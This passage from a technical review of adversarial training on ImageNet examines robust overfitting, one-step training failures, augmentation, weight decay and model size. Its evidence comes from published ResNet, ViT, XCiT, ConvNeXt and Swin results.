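| ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| ℓ2 attack | 37.0% | 5.2% | 59.9% | 36.8% |

(They give the ℓ2 radius as 76/255 in their tables, 128/255 in the main text and 3 in the appendix. The appendix is probably right, because it also gives a step size of 0.5, which would overshoot 76/255 in a single step.)

The declines of 22.8 and 31.8 points are far larger than the 8.2 points on CIFAR-10, and luck in picking the best epoch can't explain them. Rice and colleagues started the ℓ∞ network from the released checkpoint, which had 33.6% robust accuracy, and it finished 19 points lower.

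The timing of the ℓ2 run also follows the CIFAR pattern. That network had already trained for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 and at least ten at 0.01. Its accuracy changed little until the learning rate dropped to 0.001 at epoch 150, and then fell. The ℓ∞ network had already reached a learning rate of 0.001 before its release, and it deteriorated gradually as training continued at that rate. Nobody could find the logs of its original training, so the total length of its schedule is unknown.

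These runs also differ from the overfitting seen on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by 13.5 points in one run and 23.1 in the other. Over the last five epochs of the ℓ∞ run, it had a standard deviation of 14.3 points, compared with 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Memorising the training set shouldn't make clean accuracy swing that much between epochs at such a low learning rate, so some of the decline may come from unstable training. The tables list only test errors, so they don't show whether robust training accuracy was still rising.

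Robust overfitting therefore probably occurs on ImageNet, at least when a ResNet-50 trains for a long time at a low learning rate. The ResNet-50 results may not apply to the later transformers and ConvNeXts, which used AdamW and a cosine schedule instead of stochastic gradient descent and sudden learning-rate drops.

### What the best checkpoint conceals

Keeping each run's best checkpoint is a sensible way to produce a robust network, but results reported this way don't show whether robust accuracy later declined. For example, if one network reaches 48% robust accuracy and stays there, while another reaches 48% at epoch 200 and ends at 38%, both are reported as 48%.

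Debenedetti and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the best FGSM accuracy. Citing the earlier work, they describe this as a precaution against robust overfitting, not as a response to a decline they had seen. Singh and colleagues choose their checkpoint using images outside the test set, but this doesn't show what happened to the network after that checkpoint either.

In the light-recipe study, Debenedetti and colleagues plot training and validation accuracy for XCiT-S12, XCiT-M12 and XCiT-L12, but they do not give numerical final-epoch scores. Both curves measure accuracy under FGSM, a weak attack. A network can keep its FGSM accuracy while losing robustness to stronger attacks, so even a flat validation curve would not rule out a decline under AutoAttack.

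In the slides for their study, Singh and colleagues state that their training scheme scales "without overfitting" and that the convolutional stem helps make this possible over longer training. The slides don't define overfitting or compare best and final checkpoints. If overfitting here means a late loss of robustness, the published scores offer little support for the claim about the stem, because networks with a patch stem gained at least as much from 300 epochs.

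The claim fits the results better if overfitting means specialising in the attack used for training. Against ℓ2 attacks, which none of these networks trained on, the extra epochs raised accuracy by 0.6 to 3.3 points with a convolutional stem, but changed it by only −0.1 to +0.2 points with a patch stem. A network can specialise without becoming less robust to the attack it trained on.

The 300-epoch runs limit how early a decline in accuracy could have begun. Their learning rate is still about 97% of its maximum at epoch 50 and doesn't fall to half until epoch 160. Networks usually reach their best accuracy after the learning rate has dropped a long way. Since every 300-epoch network had a higher peak accuracy than its 50-epoch counterpart, each probably kept improving well into the second half of the run. Accuracy could still have fallen in the last few dozen epochs. Running AutoAttack on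 the final checkpoints, if someone still has them, would show whether this happened without any new training.

XCiT-S12's 9.42-point gain from light augmentation compares the best checkpoint of each run, so a late decline under heavy augmentation can't explain it. But if heavy augmentation had prevented a decline without raising the peak, as MixUp nearly did in the first CIFAR experiments, these scores wouldn't show that benefit. Early stopping recovers the peak anyway, so the benefit would be modest in practice and would mainly make the choice of checkpoint less important.

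### Dataset size, perturbation radius and augmentation

ImageNet has far more images than CIFAR, its usual perturbation radius is half as large, and its standard crop is more varied. Each difference could plausibly reduce robust overfitting, but none of these studies isolates the effect of any one of them on ImageNet.

The simplest argument is about dataset size. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, so a network has about 25 times as much to memorise as on CIFAR-10. But these images are split among 1,000 classes, leaving about 1,280 per class, compared with 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 500 on CIFAR-100. It isn't obvious whether the total or the number per class matters more. The ResNet-50 runs show that 1.28 million images are not enough to prevent a decline, though they might delay it.

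A proper test would train the same network on ImageNet subsets of different sizes, for the same number of weight updates, and report the final accuracy of each. Debenedetti and colleagues came close to this when they trained XCiT-S12 with the canonical recipe on both 100 classes and the full dataset, but they kept only the best checkpoint from each run, and the repeated batches in the 100-class run would complicate the comparison anyway.

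The best evidence on how the perturbation radius affects robust overfitting comes from CIFAR-10. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) plot robust accuracy on training and test images for networks trained at 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, and find that robust overfitting becomes more severe as the radius grows. If the same holds on ImageNet, training at 4/255 should produce a smaller decline in robust test accuracy than training at 8/255.

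They explain this through features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a network rule out birds and frogs, but they also raise its score for "truck" when the image shows a car. Early in training, the benefit outweighs this drawback. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and relying on details found only in cars, even though this makes it less robust on new images. A larger radius makes shared features more harmful, because the attack can exploit them to push the prediction towards the wrong class.

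To measure how much a network uses shared features, Wei and colleagues look at its last layer, which multiplies each feature g_k(x) of an image by a weight W_{ik} to get the score for class i. For each class, they average these products over attacked test images of that class to get a vector A_i. They then add up the positive similarities between different classes:

$$\text{CAS} = \sum_{i \ne j} \max\left(0,\; \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|}\right)$$

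A high value means the network relies on the same features for many classes. In a 200-epoch run with a ResNet-18, this measure rose until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108, and was much lower by the end. That fits the proposed explanation but doesn't establish the direction of causation, since a network that memorises its training images for some other reason might also stop using shared features.

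The explanation doesn't give a clear prediction for ImageNet. The smaller radius should help, but many ImageNet classes are similar, such as breeds of dog, so a network has more shared features to lose. A radius of 4/255 also isn't equally demanding on both datasets, because an ImageNet image at the usual resolution has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR image, and the attack can change all of them. The ResNet-50 that lost 22.8 points trained at 4/255, so that radius doesn't rule out a large decline.

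There is even less evidence on augmentation. Rice and colleagues kept the settings of the released ResNet-50s, which probably meant light augmentation. If so, the varied crops used in ImageNet training did not prevent robust overfitting in those networks. On CIFAR, harder and more diverse augmentation clearly reduced the decline in robust accuracy, and it may do the same on ImageNet. Testing this would require training the same ImageNet network with light and heavy augmentation and comparing the robust accuracy of the final checkpoints.

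The learning-rate schedule may matter more than any of these. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues used TRADES to train a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet on two schedules each. Three of the four runs overfitted. The exception was the ResNet-18 on the shorter schedule, which lasted 100 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90. Rice and colleagues suggest that this run ended too soon for overfitting to appear and that the smaller network had less capacity to overfit.

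Modern ImageNet schedules may also end before robust overfitting begins. The light recipe, for example, spends only ten epochs at its lowest learning rate. If this is why its networks don't visibly lose robustness, training them longer at that rate could still make them do so.

### Networks that resist only the training attack

A network can also lose robustness because the training attack is too weak. Mądry and colleagues described this overfitting to one-step attacks, which researchers now call catastrophic overfitting. Unlike robust overfitting, it leaves accuracy high under the training attack and lowers it only under a stronger one.

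Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting can occur independently. When Rice and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs using FGSM with a step size of 10/255, it eventually suffered catastrophic overfitting. Reducing the step size to 7/255 prevented this, but robust accuracy still fell from a best of 46.3% to 40.2% at the end of training. Catastrophic overfitting probably did not cause the ResNet-50 declines on ImageNet, because those networks trained with five or seven attack steps.

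One-step training did not work well for the largest XCiT, XCiT-L12. Debenedetti and colleagues first trained it with one step, as they had the smaller networks, and found it less robust than XCiT-M12 despite having more than twice as many parameters.

| Attack on the RobustBench images | XCiT-M12, one-step training | XCiT-L12, one-step training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | 51.50% | 52.22% |
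| APGD with cross-entropy | 47.58% | 46.14% |
| Full AutoAttack | 45.24% | 43.78% |

XCiT-L12 had higher robust accuracy than XCiT-M12 under ten-step PGD but lower under APGD, although both attacks are designed to raise the same cross-entropy loss. Changing from PGD to APGD lowered the accuracy of XCiT-L12 by 6.1 points and that of XCiT-M12 by only 3.9. The other three attacks in AutoAttack lowered each network's accuracy by about a further 2.3 points. The larger drop for XCiT-L12 therefore came from perturbations that PGD had failed to find.

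More steps of ordinary PGD might not have found these adversarial examples either. On the full validation set, increasing PGD from ten steps to 100 lowered XCiT-M12's accuracy only from 51.71% to 51.53%. That is about four points above its APGD score on the RobustBench images. (The caption for these PGD results gives a radius of 8/255, but the scores match those at 4/255.) APGD adapts its step size, and Debenedetti and colleagues ran it with restarts from five random points. These differences between the attacks probably explain most of the gap.

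Retraining XCiT-L12 with two attack steps instead of one raised its AutoAttack score from 43.78% to 47.60%, above that of XCiT-M12. ConvNeXt-T gained only 1.1 points from a second step, so the 3.8-point gain suggests that one-step training had partly failed on XCiT-L12. This failure was much milder than catastrophic overfitting, which made it harder to detect. A PGD check usually exposes a complete failure, but here ten-step PGD ranked the weaker network first.

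Debenedetti and colleagues ran into a more obvious problem with XCiT-S12 at 8/255, which they call label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation's pattern can reveal the label. A network may learn to recognise this pattern and do well on attacked training images without becoming robust. Switching to two-step perturbations, which are less predictable, solved the problem.

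One-step training doesn't always fail at the larger radius. Debenedetti and colleagues later fine-tuned the same XCiT-S12 on Caltech-101, a smaller set of photographs, for 20 epochs with one attack step at 8/255, and it reached 61.74% accuracy under AutoAttack. The robustness it already had from two-step training or the short fine-tuning could have prevented the failure.

Choosing checkpoints by FGSM accuracy is risky in one-step training, because if a network begins to exploit the training attack, its FGSM accuracy may rise as its true robustness falls. This method would then select the epochs where the failure is worst. It is unclear whether this happened to the one-step XCiT-L12, since an earlier checkpoint might have scored above 43.78%. Choosing with a stronger attack on held-out images, as Singh and colleagues did for their larger networks, would protect against both this failure and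 robust overfitting.

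## Which models gain from heavy augmentation, and why

Heavy augmentation may help mainly large models, which could explain the conflicting ImageNet results. The clearest failures involved networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, while the record-setting ViT-B of Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal had 86 million.

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that whether a model gains from heavy augmentation depends on its capacity. A small network uses up capacity fitting perturbed versions of distorted and blended images, without improving as much on ordinary ones. A large network can fit these perturbed images and still have capacity left over.

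The trade-off is easier to see if we split robust test error into robust error on the original training images and the gap between training and test error. Switching from light to heavy augmentation changes both:

$$\Delta_{\text{test}} = \Delta_{\text{train}} + \Delta_{\text{gap}}$$

Heavy augmentation usually raises the training error and narrows the gap between training and test error. Suppose it narrows the gap by four points in both a small and a large network. If the small network's training error rises by seven points, it loses three points of robust accuracy, while a large network whose training error rises by one point gains three.

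The argument is about whether a network can learn features that work across all the variations that augmentation produces. No network fits every augmented image, because MixUp and CutMix can pair ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs in about 820 billion ways, and a 300-epoch run processes only 384 million images.

If limited capacity explains why some models don't gain from heavy augmentation, the benefit should grow with model size within one family of networks. A network that is too small should also lose clean accuracy, since it can't fit the augmented images even before the attack. Training it for more epochs shouldn't help much, because that adds no parameters.

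### Six networks in order of size

These are the closest available comparisons of light and heavy augmentation on ImageNet.

| Network | Parameters | Starting weights | Robust accuracy, light → heavy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-N12 (100 classes) | 3M | Random | 39.22% → 35.38% | −3.8 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 22M | Random | 34.72% → 34.08% | −0.6 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 23M | Clean | 43.6% → 44.0% | +0.4 |
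| XCiT-S12 | 26M | Random | 38.78% → 29.36% | −9.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 29M | Clean | 45.3% → 47.5% | +2.2 |
| Swin-S | 50M | Apparently random | 48.7% → 54.9% | +6.2 |

The rows differ in reliability. The XCiT-N12 figures come from a single attack, the PoolFormer runs also differ in ε warm-up, and the Swin-S figures come from only 1,000 test images. For Swin-S, "heavy" means adding RandAugment and MixUp to the study's own baseline.

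Size alone can't explain which networks gain from heavy augmentation. The smallest network lost accuracy and the largest gained the most, which fits the claim that larger networks benefit more. But the four networks with 22 to 29 million parameters ranged from a loss of 9.4 points to a gain of 2.2, and XCiT-S12 did far worse than ViT-S despite having more parameters.

The two XCiTs also seem to contradict the first prediction, since the larger one lost more than twice as much. The prediction can reasonably be defended, though, if capacity matters relative to the amount of data. XCiT-N12 trained on about 128,000 images and XCiT-S12 on 1.28 million, so both had between 20 and 25 parameters per training image, and in that sense XCiT-S12 was not really larger. But this doesn't explain why XCiT-S12 lost more, or why heavy augmentation left its clean accuracy almost unchanged.

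The capacity argument fits ConvNeXt-T less well, although Debenedetti and colleagues proposed it when discussing this network's collapse under heavy augmentation. Singh and colleagues later trained nearly the same network with heavy augmentation to 47.5% robust accuracy, three points above its result with the light recipe. Its 29 million parameters were therefore enough to represent a good solution, but the earlier runs did not reach one.

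The third prediction is wrong for ViT-S. Its robust accuracy under heavy augmentation rose by 4.1 points when training went from 50 to 300 epochs, so it had not run out of capacity after 50. XCiT-N12 is still the best example of a network that is too small, because heavy augmentation also lowered its clean accuracy by 10.8 points. But nobody reported a longer run for XCiT-N12, which would show whether it lacked capacity or training time.

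### Starting weights and architecture

ConvNeXt-T provides the best evidence that starting weights matter, because researchers have tried heavy augmentation on it from both random weights and clean weights (those from ordinary training). Two groups failed with random weights, while starting from clean weights worked. XCiT-S12 has been tested only from random weights. Repeating the comparison from clean weights would show whether its 9.4-point loss also came from random initialisation.

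A clean start usually gives the network useful features and earlier training with MixUp, CutMix and RandAugment. Singh and colleagues started ViT-M, a transformer with 39 million parameters, from published weights trained with three augmentations instead of the heavy set. After 50 epochs of adversarial training with heavy augmentation, it reached 47.2% robust accuracy, between ViT-S (39.2%) and ViT-B (50.0%), all with patch stems. Less earlier training on heavily augmented images did not visibly lower its accuracy, but this is weak evidence because there is no ViT-M that started from a heavily augmented network for comparison.

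Starting weights alone don't determine whether a model gains from heavy augmentation. ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S started from clean-trained weights and gained almost nothing in 50 epochs, while Swin-S apparently gained after starting from random weights.

Architecture also seems to matter, but the models don't split by whether they use convolutions or attention. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S uses convolutions and responded to heavy augmentation much like ViT-S. Both models keep a constant grid, so every block works on the same number of image positions. XCiT also keeps a constant grid, and it lost accuracy. ConvNeXt and Swin merge neighbouring positions in stages, so later blocks work on a coarser grid, and both gained from heavy augmentation.

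PoolFormer is an exception to the pattern, since it also works in stages but gained nothing. It may have had other problems, as it reached only about 34% with either kind of augmentation. Differences in starting weights and schedule could also explain the pattern, and with so few networks it could be a coincidence. If the pattern is real, staged networks may learn faster because the assumption that nearby pixels are related is built into their design. Constant-grid networks would then need more epochs to benefit.

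The first layers can't explain why XCiT does worse with heavy augmentation. Replacing the patch stem with a convolutional one made ViT-S much more robust, but XCiT already has a convolutional stem.

### Schedule and attack steps

ConvNeXt-T gained accuracy from heavy augmentation in 50 epochs, while XCiT-S12 lost accuracy with it in 110 epochs, so a short schedule alone doesn't explain why heavy augmentation hurts. It may explain why ViT-S showed no gain, but testing this would require the missing 300-epoch run with light augmentation.

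Starting from weights trained on clean images can replace part of a long adversarial training schedule. In a comparison compiled by Wang and Li, a 198-million-parameter ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem reached 57.7% robust accuracy after 100 epochs from such a start. Liu and colleagues' version, trained without pretrained weights, reached 58.5% after 300 epochs. Both used three attack steps, so the shorter run took 400 passes per image instead of 1,200. It finished 0.8 points behind, though the different stems may account for some of this result, and the pass count again leaves out ordinary training.

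Wang and Li also offer the most detailed evidence on how heavy augmentation interacts with attack steps. Their 2024 ImageNet recipe combines RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix with weight decay and stochastic depth, and has two training stages. The first lasts 200 epochs and uses 112×112 images with one PGD step. The second lasts 20 epochs and uses 224×224 images with three steps. By the usual count this comes to 480 passes per image, but 400 of them use the smaller images, which need about a quarter of the computation of the larger ones.

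They varied the number of attack steps in each stage on a ViT-B and measured robust accuracy against 20-step PGD.

| Attack steps, first stage | Attack steps, second stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |

Stronger attacks in the long first stage did not change robustness and slightly lowered clean accuracy. Using one-step attacks throughout reduced the result by only 1.9 points. This ViT-B did well even though it trained on heavily augmented images with mostly one-step attacks, which is evidence against Debenedetti and colleagues' suspicion that heavy augmentation does harm by making one-step attacks ineffective.

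Two things limit the comparison. The attack has only a quarter as many pixel values to change in a small image as in a full-size one, so one step may come closer to the worst case. PGD can also miss a partial failure of one-step training, as it did with XCiT-L12, so AutoAttack might show a larger drop in robust accuracy for the run that used one step throughout.

The second stage had a large effect for its length. Without it, the ViT-B had 39.3% robust accuracy and 68.5% clean accuracy. Using the same extra computation to lengthen the first stage instead gave much worse results. Epoch counts are therefore a poor way to compare schedules when the image size and attack change during training. Training with full-size images in both stages reached 54.5% robust accuracy, two points more than the default, but the first stage took about four times as much computation.

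### The conflict over weight decay

Debenedetti and colleagues suggested that the light recipe's weight decay of 0.5 made up for its lack of heavy augmentation. If so, strong weight decay should help less in a recipe that also uses heavy augmentation.

Singh and colleagues tried 0.5 with heavy augmentation, starting from clean initialisation and training for 50 epochs. Robust accuracy fell from 44.0% to 37.2% on ViT-S and from 47.5% to 27.5% on ConvNeXt-T, both with convolutional stems. Lowering weight decay to 0.005 instead gave 44.0% and 47.2%, almost the same as the default of 0.05. (Their main text says that varying weight decay around the default had no impact on robustness, which fits the lower value but not the higher one.)

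To measure substitution, we need robust accuracy R for all four combinations of augmentation and weight decay on the same network:

$$I = \big[R(\text{light},\,0.5) - R(\text{light},\,0.05)\big] - \big[R(\text{heavy},\,0.5) - R(\text{heavy},\,0.05)\big]$$

A positive I means that strong weight decay helps more, or hurts less, when augmentation is light. Each study ran three of the four combinations, and each left out a different one.

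| Network | Light, 0.05 | Light, 0.5 | Heavy, 0.05 | Heavy, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12, random weights, 110 epochs | 38.78% | 41.78% | 29.36% | not tested |
| ConvNeXt-T, clean start, 50 epochs | 45.3% | not tested | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| ViT-S, clean start, 50 epochs | 43.6% | not tested | 44.0% | 37.2% |

Strong weight decay added 3.0 points in the first row and removed 20.0 in the second. The rows also differ in network, starting weights, schedule and attack steps, so together they are not good evidence of a large interaction.

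Substitution also doesn't obviously predict a 20-point fall. If heavy augmentation already supplied the regularisation ConvNeXt-T needed, more weight decay should have been redundant or mildly harmful. Liu and colleagues found something closer to this with Swin-S, which lost 1.7 points as weight decay rose from 0 to 0.1. A much larger fall suggests something else went wrong.

At the peak learning rate, a weight decay of 0.5 would by itself shrink a weight by about 37% over an epoch in the later study by Singh and colleagues, compared with 46% in the light recipe, so the setting was not effectively stronger in the later study. Singh and colleagues used twice the learning rate, but their batches were larger, so an epoch had only about 920 steps.

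A more likely explanation is that strong weight decay destroyed the benefit of the clean start. Ignoring gradient updates, the fraction of a starting weight that remains after a series of steps is

$$\prod_t (1-\eta_t \lambda) \approx \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_t \eta_t\Big)$$

where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. During the ten-epoch warm-up, the learning rate averages about 0.0005 over 9,200 steps, so its sum is 4.6. With λ = 0.05, about 79% of each starting weight remains at the end of the warm-up. With λ = 0.5, only 10% remains. By the end of all 50 epochs, the figures are 32% and 0.001%.

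The light recipe started from random weights, so it could not lose anything in this way. ViT-S fell to 37.2%, closer to the 34.4% it reached from random weights with random crops than to its usual 44.0%. ConvNeXt-T, which had failed to train from random weights with heavy augmentation, fell furthest.

This explanation is only a hypothesis. Gradient updates rebuild useful weights as decay shrinks them, and normalisation layers cancel much of the effect when all the weights in a layer shrink together. Running the combination missing from the second and third rows would test it. If strong weight decay also ruins a clean-initialised ConvNeXt-T under light augmentation, the starting weights are probably the cause. If it helps, as it did with XCiT-S12, the substitution account becomes much more convincing.

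Other results show that the right weight decay depends on the whole recipe. PoolFormer collapsed at 0.5 even with light augmentation, while ConvNeXt-T trained well at that value. The ViT-B of Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal trained well with heavy augmentation and a weight decay of 0.3. Its learning rate was lower, so the decay probably amounted to about 14% per epoch at the peak, between the canonical and light recipes. Heavy augmentation and fairly strong weight decay can therefore work together, at least in a large network trained from random weights.

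### Networks above 80 million parameters

The most direct test of the size claim would compare light and heavy augmentation on the same large network, with everything else unchanged. None of the studies discussed here reports such a comparison above 80 million parameters, so the success of large networks trained with heavy augmentation doesn't show that the augmentation helped. Debenedetti and colleagues trained the 104-million-parameter XCiT-L12 only with light augmentation. Singh and colleagues trained ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B only with heavy augmentation, as did Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal with their ViT-B. Liu and colleagues chose their augmentation using Swin-S, which has 50 million parameters. Wang and Li compared image sizes, attack steps and fine-tuning on ViT-B, but kept the augmentation fixed.

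Some indirect evidence comes from how robust accuracy changes with network size. If heavy augmentation suits large networks better, robust accuracy should rise faster with size under heavy augmentation than under light. The gain per doubling in size is the difference in robust accuracy between two networks divided by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their parameter counts.

| Networks | Augmentation | Epochs | Robust accuracy, smaller → larger | Gain per doubling |
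|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 → XCiT-L12 | Light | 110 | 41.78% → 47.60% | 2.9 points |
| ConvNeXt-T → ConvNeXt-B | Heavy | 50 | 47.5% → 54.38% | 4.2 points |
| ViT-S → ViT-B | Heavy | 50 | 44.0% → 52.58% | 4.4 points |
| ConvNeXt-T → ConvNeXt-B | Heavy | 300 → 250 | 49.46% → 56.14% | 4.1 points |
| ViT-S → ViT-B | Heavy | 300 → 250 | 48.08% → 54.66% | 3.4 points |

(All the ViTs and ConvNeXts here have convolutional stems.)

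As the claim predicts, the gain per doubling of model size is larger in all four rows with heavy augmentation. But only one family, XCiT, used light augmentation, and it might scale less well for other reasons. XCiT-L12 also had a second attack step that XCiT-S12 lacked, and without it the first row would show a gain of only 1.0 point. For ViT, the longer schedule reduced the gain per doubling from 4.4 points to 3.4 because the small network gained more from it, so part of that network's deficit at 50 epochs was due to too little training rather than too little capacity.

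Two research groups trained Swin models, which allows a comparison within one architecture. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the EasyRobust versions, which used mostly light augmentation, reached 46.76% for Swin-S and 47.42% for Swin-B. The heavily augmented versions by Liu and colleagues reached 55.6% and 57.3% on a smaller set of test images, which is 8.8 points higher for Swin-S and 9.9 for Swin-B. These gaps are unreliable because the test images and training settings differed, but those differences should affect both sizes in much the same way. Going from 50 to 88 million parameters therefore seems to have changed the benefit of heavy augmentation very little.

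Large networks might also gain more because they can exhaust the variety in the training set and so benefit more from anything that adds to it, regardless of whether small networks run out of capacity. Wang and Li found signs of this when they trained ViT-L and the larger ViT-H. With ImageNet alone, ViT-H scored 54.8% against 20-step PGD, slightly below ViT-L's 55.0%. When they added ImageNet-21K, which has about 13 million images, and lengthened the first stage, ViT-H scored 60.5% and ViT-L 58.3%.

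Training on more distinct images helped even without longer training. Adding ImageNet-21K raised ViT-L's robust accuracy from 55.0% to 56.1% with the same number of samples seen during training. Tripling the length of the first stage then raised it to 58.3%. Wang and Li say that longer schedules brought diminishing gains when they trained ViT-L on ImageNet alone, but they give no figures.

These networks already used RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix, so heavy augmentation had not given them all the variety they could benefit from. Augmentation may become more valuable as a network grows relative to its dataset, but altered copies of the same photographs do not fully replace new ones.

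With enough new images, a long schedule also no longer means many passes through the same data. For their largest networks, Wang and Li used 5.12 billion training samples from DataComp-1B, only about four passes through the collection. They then trained for the equivalent of 30 epochs of ImageNet at 224×224 pixels and five at 336×336. ViT-H still showed no sign of reaching its limit. This part of the recipe follows earlier work on matching images with captions, so its success is weak evidence about whether a ViT-B on ImageNet needs heavy augmentation or 300 epochs.

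The missing comparison at the size of ViT-B would take fairly little compute, because the heavily augmented models have already been trained. Training ConvNeXt-B from clean initialisation with light augmentation for 50 epochs would take 150 passes per image, a fifth of the 750 that Singh and colleagues used for its 250-epoch version. Heavy augmentation added 2.2 points to ConvNeXt-T and 0.4 to ViT-S. The benefit would grow with size only if the lightly augmented versions of ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B both finished below about 52.2%, and the gap would have to exceed a point or so to rule out chance.
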